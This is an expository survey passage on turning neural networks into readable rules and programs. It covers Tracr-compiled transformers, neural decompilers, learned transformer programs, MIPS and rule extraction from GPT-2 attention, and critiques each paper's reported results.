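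Like Wentworth's renamed alarm, the rule at this point is easy to apply but impossible to connect to a machine. NeSyFOLD names each filter by comparing the areas where the filter responds with images in which every object is already labeled. If filter 54 responds mostly to bearings, "bearing" replaces the filter's number in the rule.

A name taken from labelled images is better than one chosen in advance because it describes what the filter was observed to respond to. But a filter can respond to both bearings and bolts, or to bearings only in bright light, and a one-word name leaves that out. The labels also limit the possible names, so if nobody labelled oil stains, no filter can be named after them.

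### Rebuilding a classifier from its extracted rules

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, combine extraction with fixed rules. They train a network on clinical measurements, fit a decision tree to the network's predictions, and turn the tree into rules. They then build a second network whose only units are those rules. It uses hard threshold tests and the product versions of "and" and "or". Because the tests output exactly 0 or 1, these operations match ordinary logic, and a measurement that narrowly misses a threshold is treated like any other miss.

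The researchers call the tests differentiable, but gradient descent could not adjust their thresholds, for the same reason it could not adjust the original hard alarm's thresholds.

They also tried three ways of shortening the rules. They removed rules and measured the change in accuracy, they kept rules that used the tree's most important inputs, and they calculated Shapley values, which estimate each rule's average contribution across all combinations of the other rules.

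| Classifier | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| After removing harmful rules | 11 rules, 92% | 28 rules, 73% |
| Chosen by important inputs | 5 rules, 90% | 11 rules, 66% |
| Chosen by Shapley values | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

Removing rules may have improved accuracy because some of the rules can overlap, unlike the complete paths of a tree. Two of the 14 breast-cancer rules have only one condition each, and they test different inputs. Complete paths from one tree would share its first test, so these two rules have probably lost conditions that "else" implies in an ordered list. The rebuilt network ignores order, so such rules can apply to patients they were never meant for.

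The improvement is also small. The accuracies reported as breast-cancer rules were removed all match whole numbers of patients out of 171, which is 30% of the 569 in the data. This suggests a test set of 171 patients, so the rise from 89% to 92% is only five or six more patients classified correctly. If the researchers chose the rules using the same patients as the final test, which seems likely, the true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

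Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but give no figures for it. The accuracies imply only that the four breast-cancer rules agree with the original network on between 86% and 98% of patients, and the eight diabetes rules on between 50% and 96%. Without a more precise figure, the rules can't be used to explain the network.

These clinical rules have an advantage over rules about filters or learned concepts. "Worst area" is a measurement of cell nuclei that was defined before any training, so neither the network nor the extraction can change its meaning. When a network supplies the inputs, fixed rules guarantee only that the system combines "hot" and "vibrating" as the engineer specified. Someone still has to check the machine to see whether it is hot when the network labels it "hot".

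## Programs compiled into transformers, and rules read out of them

KBANN turned rules into a network, and MofN turned the trained network back into rules. Researchers have tried both steps on transformers, the architecture behind language models, but seldom on the same model. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and small feed-forward networks, or MLPs, process each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream to predict the next token.

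### Compiling a program with Tracr

RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as an MLP does. A "select" operation determines which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values there. Together, these two operations act as an attention head. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

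One of their example programs computes, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". Suppose a machine's log has one letter per hour, and "x" means that the machine ran hot. For the log "xacx", the program works like this:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr draws a graph of the program's operations and computes the values each one can produce. It turns the test for "x" into an MLP and the averaging into an attention head, then places them in layers in order. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and constructs the weight matrices. The finished model has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the test and one for the share. It has four layers, but the first and last do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates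 attention and MLPs, starting with attention.

Every dimension in a model compiled with Tracr has a label, so an engineer can follow the calculation number by number. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools on models whose workings are already known. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model with it.

### Translating the weights back

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to reverse the compiler. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one with Tracr, and trained the decompiler to predict the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, 91% of its outputs compiled, 73% did the same thing as the original program, and 26% were identical to it. In one case, the original replaced negative numbers with zero and the decompiler's version took the absolute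 value, but the results were always the same because the input was a count, which is never negative.

The 73% may somewhat overstate the decompiler's performance. In a sample of the training programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the data, so the decompiler had probably been trained on some of the test functions. But a wrong translation is easy to catch by running the program and the transformer on the same inputs.

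A bigger limitation is that the decompiler has only worked on compiled weights, which are sparse and orderly, while gradient descent produces dense, unstructured ones. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it translates. Thurnherr and Riesen don't call its output human-readable, because a person can need several minutes to work out what one of these short programs does.

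*A new approach to interpretability* (Leonhart, 2026) describes Sutra, Leonhart's programming language, whose programs compile to graphs of arithmetic on arrays of numbers. Gradient descent can adjust some of these numbers, and the system then writes the trained values back into Sutra code. That code recompiles to a graph that behaves the same as the trained one, up to floating-point precision. So far this is a proof of concept for parameters chosen in advance. The post gives no task sizes or accuracy figures, and the models are not transformers.

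Leonhart presents this as an answer to Wentworth's argument about labels, because anyone can check that the code and the network match without knowing what the names mean. That is true, but a match doesn't show that the code is readable. The fine-tuned alarm could become the line "sound the alarm if 3.1 × hot + 2.9 × vibrating + 3.0 × low oil pressure is above 4.5". This reproduces the alarm exactly, including its leakage, but a reader still has to work out that it roughly means "at least two of three". A network with a million weights would become an equally exact program with a million numbers. Leonhart says the method describes the process a network carries out, not what its representations mean, and leaves open whether such a description is useful.

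### Compiled weights after further training

There is little evidence about what training does to a compiled transformer, and it comes from very simple programs.

Trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this overlap, called superposition, as a major obstacle to interpretation. Compiled models don't have superposition, so Lindner and colleagues introduced it by freezing the compiled weights and using gradient descent to train a single matrix that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The loss penalised wrong answers and any departure from each layer's original output.

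The program for counting "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, it mostly kept separate space for the variables it needed and dropped the letters "a", "b" and "c", which don't affect the answer.

Compression changed a sorting program more. The program works out each number's place in the sorted list, then moves the number there. The compiled model stores third place out of five as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, but the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The compressed model's answers were almost perfect, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It still uses the method the programmer wrote, but someone who looked for a number's place in the old format would misread it. This happened even though the compiled weights were frozen and the loss penalised such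 changes.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used Tracr to build a transformer that counts the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned its compiled weights to count "b". In some of the training data, the number of "b"s was always the number of "a"s plus a constant. If the constant is 1, a model can get those examples right by counting the "a"s and adding 1. Given a string with three "a"s and seven "b"s, it would then answer 4 instead of 7.

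The fine-tuned models kept attending to "a", as the compiled program did. Attention shifted only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was absent from the training data. Jain and colleagues call the small addition to an old ability a "wrapper". In similar transformers that had learned to count from data and were then fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability.

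The original program can therefore survive training almost intact and still be a false description of what the model does. An engineer who found the counter for "a" would have a real part of the calculation but would miss the wrapper that changes the answer. In the alarm, by contrast, the meaning of the "worn bearing" unit itself changed.

*Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) compiled programs into the weights of a controller for a simple simulated computer, rather than a transformer. Starting from an imperfect version of a program, gradient descent found a new algorithm with a lower loss than the ideal version of the original.

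### Transformers that convert to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) start without a program but restrict the transformer so that they can convert it into one after training. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream. An attention head reads three named variables. A table sets which value of the first matches each value of the second, and each position copies the third variable from the nearest matching position. An MLP reads two variables and is a lookup table.

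Training has to choose the variables and fill in the tables. As in the logic gate networks, it draws these choices at random with Gumbel noise, and it lowers the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 so that the choices become definite. The researchers then keep the most probable choices and convert the model to Python. The code behaves exactly like the rounded transformer, but it can be long. Accuracy here is the share of output tokens that are correct:

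| Task | Longest input | Accuracy | Lines of code | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each letter's occurrences | 8 | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Reverse a string | 8 | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Sort | 8 | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| List letters by frequency | 8 | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets | 16 | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |

A person can sort or reverse a string in a few lines of RASP. The learned programs are longer, partly because they combine rules of thumb. In one sorting program, an early position checks whether the input contains a 1, and a later position checks for a 4. Each check is easy to follow, and a programmer can pause the code at any line with an ordinary debugger, but the program doesn't follow a single sorting method. The learned programs also scaled badly. With the input length and vocabulary size both doubled to 16, their accuracy in the hardest case was more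 than 50 percentage points below a standard transformer's.

The programs did better at labelling names in news reports. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and about 14,000 training sentences, the program had an F1 score of 76.1%, compared with 70.5% for a standard transformer trained on the same sentences and 66.2% for giving each word its most common label.

One experiment in the same paper comes close to KBANN's full cycle. Reversing a string takes three steps: find the length, subtract the current position, and copy the letter at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues set parts of a transformer by hand to follow this method, trained it on strings of up to 16 letters, and measured the accuracy of the resulting program in three runs:

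| Parts set at random before training | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Only the MLP's table and the final classifier | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Also which variables the MLP reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Also the first head's matching table | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Also which variables the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Also the second head's matching table | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
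| Also which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

The paper overstates its result when it concludes that the model fails if even one attention component starts at random. Leaving out the first head's matching table did much less damage than leaving out the others. Still, a mostly complete program clearly helped gradient descent find a solution that it missed without one. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the parts set by hand kept their meanings during training.

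### Code from small recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for recovering Python code from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then groups the hidden states into clusters, tries to interpret the clusters as bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that connect them.

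If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. Each state is then 1.5 times an integer (1, 2, 4 or 5) plus 0.2, and can stand for that integer. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit.

The benchmark had 62 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 numbers, and a network had learned each task perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 in total. Current language models would probably solve more, but a program written from examples may use a different method from the network's.

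### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with small transformers with standard components and ordinary training. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program in a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear formula can replace each normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream. But the program has a separate variable for every path through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth, much as DeepRED's rules can. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

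The next step removes every part of the program that has little effect on the answers. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which compute each letter's share of the string and output the letter with the largest share. Where possible, the method also replaces learned matrices with simple named operations, such as "match equal letters".

One example of the result is a program that copies strings that have no repeated letters. It records which letter comes before each position, finds the position that follows the current letter, and outputs the letter there. If the string is "bda" and the copy so far is "b", the program finds the "d" that follows "b" and outputs it. Researchers had already found this pattern, called an induction head, by inspecting language models by hand.

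Huang and colleagues trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's output at every position that mattered on at least 90% of test inputs.

| Kind of task | Model still worked on longer strings | Model failed on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 |
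| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

The researchers suggest that decompilation failed on the models that couldn't handle longer strings because those models had never learned a short program. This is plausible, but decompilation also failed on five models that could handle longer strings. It worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 levels deep, but failed for up to 3 levels because the linear formula couldn't replace the normalisation steps.

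Line counts also make these programs look simpler than they are. One line can contain a matrix with an entry for every pair of letters or positions, and some steps remain small neural networks that a person has to interpret from sample inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

### Rules for attention in GPT-2 small

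In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, a real language model with 144 attention heads. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's activations into features that are each active only occasionally. They then wrote rules for when each head's output features are active.

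The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as one that activates a feature when the current word is "then" and "If" appears earlier. An absence rule suppresses a feature. A Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might promote "English", for example, while "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. A counting rule arises when a text matches both kinds of rule and the outcome depends on how often each pattern occurs.

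About 100 skip-gram rules described most of the sampled features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was also fairly easy because it left out passages where the feature was weakly active. For each feature, it used the 100 passages with the strongest activation and 100 with none, half for choosing the rules and half for testing them. Absence rules appeared in more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. People can easily miss these rules when they look only at examples that activate a feature.

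With 100 features sampled per head and 100 rules per feature, describing the whole sample would take 1.44 million rules, which would cover only part of the attention and none of the MLPs. The rules' conditions are words in the first layer but features from earlier layers after that, so a reader would need descriptions of those earlier features to understand the later rules.
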